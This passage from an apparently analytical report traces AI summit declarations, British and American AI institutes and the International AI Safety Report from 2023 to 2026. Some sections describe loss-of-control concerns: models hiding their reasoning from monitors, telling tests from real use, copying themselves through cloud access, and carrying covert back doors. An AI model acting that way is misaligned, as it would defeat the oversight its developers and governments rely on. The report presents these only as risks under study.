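Tasioulas and colleagues called the declaration "a welcome shift" away from safety rhetoric centred on existential threats. They thought sustainability, human rights, inclusion and the future of work were concerns that countries really shared. Their view continued the present-harms objection of 2023. They were still disappointed in the summit because the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI.

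*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, also welcomed the change. It praised Vance for rejecting European precaution in favour of "permissionless innovation", meaning that companies need no approval before they try something new. The think tank wanted governments to regulate less, whereas the Oxford commentators wanted them to regulate different harms.

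Ó hÉigeartaigh's reply mainly counters the hope that present harms would get more attention. He wrote that the organizers had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority, and that discussion of current harms was "also notably muted". The statement supports him. Its signatories agreed to set up a network of observatories on jobs and welcomed another on energy, but they set no limits and created no rights. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an important step forward, but he also asked for stronger international efforts against systemic risks and harms to particular groups. The summit dropped catastrophic risk, but the attention went more to investment than to the people whom critics of Bletchley had wanted to protect.

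Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want the next host, India, to restore the old agenda. He argued that a summit covering rapid growth, extreme risk and social justice together would do none of them well and would set their supporters against one another. He preferred separate talks among the countries with the most advanced AI, limited to the security of the most capable models. The United States might accept such talks more readily, since they would not require broad regulation. Some European officials had lost patience and told CSIS they might ask for the summits to end.

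### Britain's frontier AI bill

If Britain refused to sign because the statement did too little about security, its own laws should reflect some of that concern. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws, Starmer's new Labour government had promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. BusinessCloud at the time quoted Leigh Bates of the accountancy firm PwC, who expected "legally binding rules" that would at first apply to a small number of companies.

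The government has not introduced that bill. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, described AI legislation as "conspicuously absent" from the King's Speech of 13 May 2026. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found measures affecting AI spread across other bills.

Pressure grew in the autumn, after AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government websites in several countries. By then Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer and brought his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, into the cabinet. *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson conceded in September that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". At Labour's conference, however, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports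 his argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban.

Days later the government chose a narrower approach. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals and water, against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". He also announced plans for responding to AI agents that cause serious harm. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he promised to "legislate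 wherever necessary".

The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest measure to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article by Smith (2026) against the amendment, describes much wider powers. By her account, if an essential service such as an energy company relied on an AI company's model, ministers could inspect that company anywhere in the world, order it to test the model and punish it if it refused. Even on her reading, the powers depend on who uses a model and not on how dangerous it is, so a frontier model that no British hospital or power company had adopted would apparently fall outside them.

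A committee of MPs found this approach inadequate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, says that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It lists ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models for testing, require incident reports and halt a release. Britain's safety institute tests models only because companies let it.

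On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law. He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He added that the problem was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). That same week the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become normal practice.

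Reynolds's fear has some basis. Narayan had told Parliament in October that the government had spent weeks working with the laboratories and Washington to "retain access" for its testers, and Constantin reports that officials worry the institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain creates a new regulator. The evidence on public releases is less alarming. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has binding rules for frontier models and Britain does not, so the four-point difference is a rough guide to how much such rules might affect releases, though other European laws probably account for part of it. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold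 in Britain.

Britain was the first government to sponsor the norm, and it still acts on part of it. Its ministers say loss of control is a danger, pay for testing and have sought some legal powers. But they have left the promised bill unwritten for more than two years, and they now argue that a country without leading AI developers of its own cannot impose the norm's central duty alone. This makes action at home depend on joint action with other countries, whereas the Bletchley signatories had promised both. Burnham has said he will use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to develop a "new global code" for AI in 2027.

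## Did the institutions created by the summits keep working on catastrophic risk?

Britain did not write its frontier AI bill, but it kept funding the safety institute that Sunak had founded in 2023. Between February and December 2025, governments removed "safety" from the names of that institute, its American counterpart and the international network connecting them, though the scientific report commissioned by the Bletchley summit kept the word in its title.

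In the mildest case, a government renames an institution and the staff carry on with the same work. It may instead narrow the institution's scope, so that staff stop studying some risks and continue with others. It may also change the institution's function, for example by telling people who used to check an industry's products to promote them. A change of function would damage the frontier risk norm most and could be the hardest to notice, because the institution might still employ good scientists and test models.

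### The British institute's new name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government dropped one area of work, writing that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child abuse.

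Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who still chaired it, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Both had reason to play down the change, though Hogarth knew the early work at first hand. But dropping its work on bias did narrow the institute's scope. This did not directly weaken the frontier risk norm, which has never covered bias, but people who had complained since 2023 that governments neglected AI's present harms now had one fewer official body to turn to.

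More important for the norm, the announcement listed only dangers from people misusing AI and did not mention models that act against human intent. Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave much the same list of weapons, cyberattacks and crimes when he explained the new name to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. But in a written statement to Parliament on the same day, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, he cited the first full International AI Safety Report and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". He said Britain could not ignore them and the institute would be "critical to this mission", so loss of control stayed within its remit.

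Kyle also gave an economic reason for the work. After describing the government's plan to make Britain rich through AI, he said that "none of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks", according to the official record, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The leaders at Seoul had similarly treated safety as a means to innovation. This argument can protect an institute's budget under a government that cares mainly about growth, but it would help less if safety ever required slower growth.

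AI Now (2025), a research group that had sent a representative to Bletchley, suspected that the institute's function was changing and objected to its partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. It thought the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' vulnerabilities to cyberattack could be dangerous. Officials who help the armed forces adopt a technology might well be slower to call it unsafe. The government said the partnership's purpose was to assess the risks of frontier AI, which is close to the institute's original job.

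The government's new agreement with Anthropic, announced in the same press release, created a similar conflict of interest. The two would explore how AI could improve public services, and Anthropic's chief executive hoped that government agencies would use its Claude models. A separate unit of the government handled the agreement, but the institute was supposed to judge how dangerous Anthropic's models were.

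### The British institute's work since 2025

In October 2026 Narayan said that the institute had more than a hundred technical experts, up from just over thirty in May 2024. Its funding is harder to compare. Sunak's original taskforce had £100 million. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget provided another £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. But only part of the new money is for testing frontier models, because it also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

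The AI Security Institute has also moved closer to the prime minister. The government's website now describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, although the institute's own site still places it in the science department. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security.

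Much of the AI Security Institute's published research fits the 2025 announcement. The institute has compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models and found that the best open models were only some months behind and catching up, which bears directly on misuse. It has also published large experiments on how AI models persuade people, a subject Kyle had not listed, so its staff seem to have interpreted "security" fairly broadly.

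In late 2026 the institutions gave more public attention to control. The institute warned British policymakers that monitoring of AI models was improving too slowly compared with the models themselves, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *AI safety*. Monitoring means watching what a model does, and often the reasoning it writes out, for signs that it is misbehaving. If a model can tell that somebody is watching, or can hide its reasoning, a clean record is much weaker evidence that it is behaving well.

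In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, sent on 29 November, the institute's two directors went further. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain whether AI would eventually build better AI with no human involvement. They also believed, though they stressed how unsure they were, that AI capabilities could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". In another passage, quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

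The letter is the best evidence that the institute had not dropped its work on loss of control, the danger that the press release of February 2025 did not mention. The institute's directors stood to gain from a warning that made their work seem more important. But they qualified it heavily, and the prime minister had also heard from people at the laboratories that governments needed to intervene.

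The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs and published it. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham called the institute a "global asset" and credited Sunak with founding it. By then the institute had served three prime ministers from two parties. Burnham also gave it the new task of publishing details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries.

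The British institute narrowed its scope slightly but still studies catastrophic risk, including loss of control. It has more influence than it had in 2024 but no new legal power. Burnham told the committee that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories, but he was asking companies to cooperate voluntarily.

### The American institute's new mandate

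Unlike Kyle, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented his change as a break with the past. On 3 June 2025 he announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but would stay within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

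| Subject | British announcements, February 2025 | American announcement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Kept | Kept, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Loss of control | Missing from the press release, included in the statement to Parliament | Not mentioned |
| What ministers rejected | Work on bias and freedom of speech | "Censorship and regulations" |
| New or more prominent work | Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | Comparing American and adversary AI; resisting foreign regulation |
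| Relation to companies | Tests models "wherever they come from" | Industry's "primary point of contact" in government |

Americans disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) wrote that the new name marked a deeper change in national priorities, away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie quoted a statement that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

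Lutnick's list of duties gives both of them some support. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These tests suggest that the institute had not simply become a promotional office. The three subjects were among the dangers that governments had named at Bletchley Park and Seoul, so much of the mission continued.

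The word "demonstrable" does restrict CAISI's work, though. The Bletchley signatories had argued that people understood frontier models too poorly to wait for proof of harm. An official who must focus on demonstrable risks has a reason to put off work on dangers that no model has yet caused, most obviously loss of control. Lutnick did ask CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in the AI of America's adversaries, where he was worried about back doors and foreign influence. American models might also behave covertly, without anybody having planned it. Lutnick introduced his list of risks with "such as", so CAISI could have studied that problem without breaking its instructions, but nothing in them encouraged it to.

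Two of the other duties suggest a change of function. CAISI was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Under these instructions, CAISI can still exchange test results with allies. But if another government wanted to require tests of frontier models, CAISI might have to oppose it, even if its own scientists supported the tests. These duties matter for the claim that states should manage the risk together, whereas the narrower list of risks matters mainly for what each state does at home.

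CAISI's early publications reflect this mixture. At the end of September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported that they performed worse than leading American models and were easier to hijack. This was serious security testing, and it also made American products look better. NIST has also issued guidance on evaluating models, AI 800-2, which evaluators elsewhere have since built on. Neither publication deals mainly with catastrophic risk, but published work is a poor measure of how much CAISI did on weapons, because it was to work with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies, which have reasons to keep their results secret.

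By early 2026, CAISI had narrowed its scope to misuse and had begun defending an industry as well as studying risks. It gained new testing agreements in May 2026 but later lost part of its role.

### The international network

The two institutes had helped to launch a wider network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members came from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. They based the network on the statement of intent that ten countries and the EU, but not Kenya, had adopted at Seoul. Germany and Italy, which had also adopted the statement, took part only through the Commission, and China was not a member. In their mission statement, the members called themselves technical organizations that "aim to advance AI safety".

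They dropped that description a year later. After a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the body became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In the same press release, Narayan said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". The government expected trust to lead people to adopt AI, which would bring jobs and new business, but it did not mention weapons or loss of control in the release.

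The network's joint tests had never been mainly about catastrophic risk. The first, in 2024, tested a Meta model for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages. A later exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents and covered cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The members largely wanted to find out whether testers in different countries would get the same result from the same model. Governments needed comparable tests to share warnings about a dangerous model or agree on a threshold for one.

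In 2026 the members met again in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance on best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice for outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, keeping records, and "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Elicitation matters for dangerous capabilities because a tester who tries a few simple questions may conclude that a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, when a more persistent user could get that help. In separate guidance on what evaluators should publish, Canada's institute argued for openness, except about sensitive details of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The members planned to pay particular attention to agents in their next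 guidance.

The United States is still formally a member, but it is less clear how active it has been. British officials listed it as a member in December 2025 and again after the Seoul meeting, and the new guidance builds on NIST's. However, the three papers that members published alongside the guidance came from Singapore, Canada and France, and British officials did not say in their account of the Seoul meeting which countries sent people.

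The network's case is closest to a simple change of name. Its members were measuring models before December 2025 and still do. The new name describes that work more accurately than the old one did, but it leaves out the work's purpose. This makes it harder to criticize an institute for neglecting a serious danger, because an institute that exists to advance measurement rather than safety has done its job if it measures well, whatever it chooses to measure.

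### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition of the report. An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full report followed in January 2025. Both had advisers from thirty countries, including the United States and China.

The second full report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It lists advisers from the EU, the OECD, the United Nations and 29 countries. These countries include Mexico, New Zealand and every country that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the American government, which had supported the previous edition, declined to support this one.

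The report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that support it. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. China's participation therefore shows little more than that it wants a part in the scientific discussion. Ministers who wrote forewords committed themselves a little. Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in India, which was about to host the summit, praised tests of models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Narayan wrote mainly about trust, adoption and prosperity.

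Bengio and colleagues limited the new edition of the International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. A new United Nations scientific panel was to look at the broader effects. The narrower scope brought the report closer to the frontier risk norm, although it still has chapters on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

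According to the report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests left open whether a novice could have succeeded, since it is hard to tell how much of an obstacle getting materials and equipment still is. The evidence on cyberattacks was firmer, because criminals and groups associated with states were already using AI in their operations. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

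They made more cautious claims about loss of control. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant ways, such as working longer without supervision. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous capability might go unnoticed before release.

According to the report, the damage a misaligned model could do depends partly on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the model can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing might be able to copy itself elsewhere, while a customer service chatbot would not have that opportunity. Governments could therefore reduce the danger by limiting access and permissions, even before scientists know how to align a model reliably. Doing so would mean giving up some of the benefits, and competition gives companies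 a reason to skip slow or expensive precautions.

Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may adopt measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it helps explain why governments missed their deadline on thresholds. Researchers still found it hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before compulsory precautions are justified. The report considered only evidence published before December 2025. The British institute's directors were more worried when they wrote to Burnham almost a year later.

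The report also depends heavily on one government. Britain's institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, jointly provide its secretariat, and the British state owns the copyright. If a future British government stopped supporting it, the other 28 countries would have to find a new host.

The United States remained at least a listed member of the network after it dropped the word "safety" from its name, but stopped supporting the report, which kept the word. The network's members may have chosen a more neutral name to make it easier for the United States to stay, since they did so six months after Lutnick had renamed the American institute, but nobody involved has given that reason. If that was the reason, they kept American cooperation on testing by giving up a name that indicated what the tests were for.

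American experts stayed involved in the report when their government withdrew. Researchers from Stanford and MIT helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. The Trump administration had stepped back from assessing frontier risks with other governments, but it went on assessing some of them at home through CAISI, which still had instructions to test for them.

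## Why did more states sign the New Delhi declaration, and what did it say about risk?

In February 2026, the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as did China. The second International AI Safety Report came out the same month without American support. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsers, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Those countries make up 47% of UN members, a far larger share than at any earlier summit. But the declaration does not mention catastrophic risk, frontier models or loss of control, and it does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

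### What the signatories wrote about security

Most of the declaration is about spreading AI's benefits through cheaper access, training for workers, and use in science and public services. One of its seven sections, "Secure and Trusted AI", comes closest to the subject of the first two summits. There the signatories called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and to getting the most from the technology. They wrote that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important", and recognized the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

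"Security in AI systems" could mean protecting a hospital's chatbot from hackers or stopping a model from helping someone make a pathogen, so a government that worried about either could endorse the phrase. The signatories also did not say who should write the policy frameworks or what dangers they should cover, so it would be hard for any government to break the promise.

The word "safe" was used during the preparations. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, reports that a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing AI in developing countries. The signatories instead recognized a "Trusted AI Commons", which they described as voluntary and non-binding.

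As in Paris, officials settled the wording before the leaders met. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, differs from the final text only in small corrections. That draft was already a revision, so an earlier version may have contained more about safety.

The New Delhi signatories also did not mention the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which governments in Paris had called "essential". They referred only to "existing international and other initiatives".

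### What the companies promised

Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. Singh and colleagues count thirteen developers as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI.

The companies promised to study how people use their systems and publish anonymous, combined results, which governments could use to judge AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to improve their tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures, particularly those that developers have neglected. According to *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, the usage data is due by the next summit, and companies will probably report their progress through the G7's Hiroshima process.

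In Seoul, companies had promised to set limits on severe risk and stay below them. The copy of those commitments in AGORA also includes promises to have people inside and outside the companies test models for "severe and novel threats" and to protect unreleased models from theft. The New Delhi commitments neither cancelled these promises nor added to them. The word "frontier" in their title refers to the companies that signed rather than to the dangers of their models.

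The promise on languages is valuable in itself. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy. The promise could also improve safety a little, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language its developer never tested.

People who had campaigned on catastrophic risk disagreed about the outcome. Stuart Russell, who had signed both open letters in 2023, told Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that it was a good sign "there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed loss of control and threats to national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached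 the official outcome. Brakel's description fits the two texts better, because neither contains a promise about dangerous models that governments could later make binding.

### Why the United States, Britain and China all endorsed it

On 20 February Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." According to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026), he also warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralized control". India announced the next day that the United States had endorsed the declaration.

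The endorsement contradicts Kratsios less than it appears to. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, suggests that the Trump administration opposes binding rules and new international bodies but may accept voluntary cooperation. The declaration fits that position closely. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, includes a commitment to respect national sovereignty and creates no body with authority over anyone. Kratsios had also called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity", as long as each country wrote its own.

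The New Delhi declaration avoided most of what Americans had reportedly objected to in Paris. It mentions neither existential risk nor the United Nations, both of which Washington had reportedly wanted left out, as RUSI recalled. It discusses AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but as a reason to build efficient and affordable systems. India's working group on inclusion became a section on "Access for Social Empowerment", and the declaration does not use the word "inclusive", which Americans had also reportedly disliked. This does not prove that Washington asked for the changes.

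The American delegation also wanted to promote American technology. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios recalled that Vance had tried to move the conversation in Paris "from safety to opportunity", and encouraged other countries to build their own AI on American chips, cloud services and models. On the day he spoke, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains. Rejecting the declaration, India's main diplomatic achievement that week, would probably have hurt American interests more than endorsing it.

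Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its earlier position. The New Delhi declaration is no clearer on global governance than the Paris statement, and its security section mentions neither weapons nor cyberattacks. If Britain's stated objections had decided the matter in 2025, it should have refused again. The American position had changed since then, which supports Tasioulas and colleagues' suspicion that Britain wanted to align itself with the United States. But refusing would also have left Britain far more isolated this time, since every other G7 member endorsed the text.

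China had already signed in Paris, so its endorsement needs less explanation. The New Delhi signatories wanted to enable "all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI", which was close to what China's delegate had asked for at Bletchley. China could agree to that, and to respect for national sovereignty, without changing any of its policies.

### Ninety countries

The declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than most people expected. Its wording had hardly changed since 10 February, so officials probably spent the extra time collecting endorsements. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported Vaishnaw's first count of 86 countries and two international organizations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the combined total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*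 (2026). The ministry's list has since grown to 92. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organizations, which counts the organizations twice.

Fifty-eight countries signed in Paris and 90 in New Delhi. Higher attendance does not explain the increase, because more than 100 countries took part in each summit. The increase since Bletchley looks larger than it was, because all 27 EU members endorsed the New Delhi text individually. Counting every EU member at both Bletchley and New Delhi, support rose from 49 states to 90.

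Iran and Israel both endorsed the declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine. Of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed it too. The Bletchley declaration had accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm, but the 2026 text left it out.

In the table, the figures in brackets count every EU member as a signatory. The last three columns show how far each text affirms the norm's three claims.

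| Text | States | Share of UN members | US, UK and China | The risk is real | States have a duty to manage it | States should act together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 (49) | 15% (25%) | All three | Yes, "even catastrophic" | Partly, through their own "risk-based policies" | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 (49) | 14% (25%) | US and UK | Yes, "severe" | Yes, as "our role" | Yes, on tests and thresholds |
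| Paris statement, 2025 | 58, including the Vatican | 30% | China | Only for disinformation | No | On AI in general |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 | 47% | All three | No | No | On AI in general |

Singh and colleagues measured the same decline by counting references to "AI safety" in the declarations, and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The measure is rough, because their Seoul figure comes from the leaders' declaration, which never mentions severe or catastrophic risk. But both comparisons show that the number of signatories grew most for the declaration with the least about the norm.

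### Was breadth bought with content?

More than a third of UN members endorsed a summit declaration only once the text no longer included the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third rule of thumb applies to states that have adopted a norm, so the 90 endorsements of the New Delhi declaration do not bring the frontier risk norm any closer to its tipping point.

The signatures might be evidence for a different norm, that every country should share in AI's benefits, but even that support looks thin. The 92 signatories took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to the technology. Singh and colleagues report that only 25 countries and organizations endorsed the charter itself, so most of the 92 did not join when India asked for something slightly more specific.

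If India gave up language on risk to gain signatures, it probably did so for the United States, which refused the wordier Paris statement but accepted New Delhi's. Developing countries are a less likely reason, since several of them had accepted a text on severe risks in Seoul.

There may have been no trade. France had already dropped the norm's first two claims in Paris, without winning American support. According to Singh and colleagues, India had shifted its focus before the summit from frontier AI and its risks to practical uses and the priorities of developing countries. That focus would explain both the declaration's content and its wide appeal. India had good reasons for it, since most countries will use AI models that others build, and many fear that high costs or foreign rules will shut them out.

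A declaration that many states sign but that says little can still be useful if it keeps governments meeting. The Paris summit had split the signatories, and another split in New Delhi might have ended the series of summits. Instead, the United States and China endorsed the same summit text for the first time since Bletchley. The meeting also gave people who worked on catastrophic risk an audience. Yoshua Bengio presented the new International AI Safety Report there, and 15 research institutions, mainly from developing countries, launched a network for research on trustworthy AI. Brookings concluded that safety remained a concern, mainly as a practical problem of testing and standards.

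However, continuing the summits helps the norm only if a later host puts catastrophic risk back on the agenda. Some policymakers told Nolan that New Delhi felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering, and India announced more than $200 billion of expected investment. A future host could reasonably conclude from those results that the summits work well without discussing catastrophe.

### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

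Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications gives two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned, but here it describes how people use AI. The Seoul ministers had worried about what models might do against people's wishes. The Swiss government also wants to leave room for new developments in the field, so it could still add frontier risk.

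Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department leads the preparations, spoke for about forty countries at a UN meeting in July 2026. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). These are serious dangers, but none was among the severe risks described in Seoul. He also wanted rules that work in practice and the participation of developing countries.

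In August the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who had led the physics laboratory CERN for ten years, as its delegate for the summit. Singh and colleagues had suggested in April that Switzerland start talks on an institution like CERN to audit AI models for the whole world. Such a body would help countries that cannot afford their own tests. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) does not propose one, although it says the summit should produce joint approaches with a lasting effect.

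Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* asks for different changes at Geneva: open talks, help with visas and travel costs, and a role for civil society in designing the agenda. Groups that had to meet outside the Bletchley summit made similar complaints.

The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). It is one of the six countries whose developers signed the Seoul commitments. That gives it more direct responsibility for frontier models than Switzerland has, and a commercial interest in how governments treat them.

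### A separate track for frontier AI

The most detailed plan for bringing the subject back, whatever the host's preferences, is in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which Lucia Velasco, Robert Trager and colleagues drafted before the Paris summit. It proposes dividing the meetings into two tracks. The first would deal only with governing the most advanced AI. Countries would qualify by criteria such as their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers and domestic regulations, and the leading laboratories would also take part. The second track, open to many more countries, would cover public benefits and AI's wider effects on society.

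Members of the first track would elect future hosts two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate their plans, and a small permanent staff would monitor earlier promises. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between summits to check progress. This arrangement might have caught the missed deadline on risk thresholds, which no one at the Paris summit was responsible for following up.

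Velasco, Bengio and twelve others renewed the proposal in July 2026, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*. They welcomed the growing participation in Paris and New Delhi, but argued that informal organization and agendas set by hosts still limited the summits' effect on policy. They did not want public engagement to come "at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI governance". Governments have now adopted at least one of the first memo's recommendations by naming hosts through 2028.

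A separate track would suit a norm that depends on a few critical states, and it would not displace India's priorities. But it would also make the informal club of Bletchley and Seoul official, leaving most countries out of decisions about models that could harm them. American consent is the harder problem, because the United States would have to be in the first track. The Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it had already rejected the kind of global governance that such a track might lead to. Even with American consent, the 2025 plan would leave each host with final authority over its summit's output, so a host that preferred to discuss investment could still keep frontier risk out of the declaration.

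## Why did the US government return to frontier AI risk in 2026?

In February 2026 the Trump administration endorsed a summit declaration that did not contain the word "risk". By mid-June the administration had asked American companies for early access to their most capable models, and had used export controls to take two models away from the public. Officials changed course mainly because one model had become very good at breaking into software, and the summits seem to have had little to do with the change.

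### What Trump revoked and what he kept

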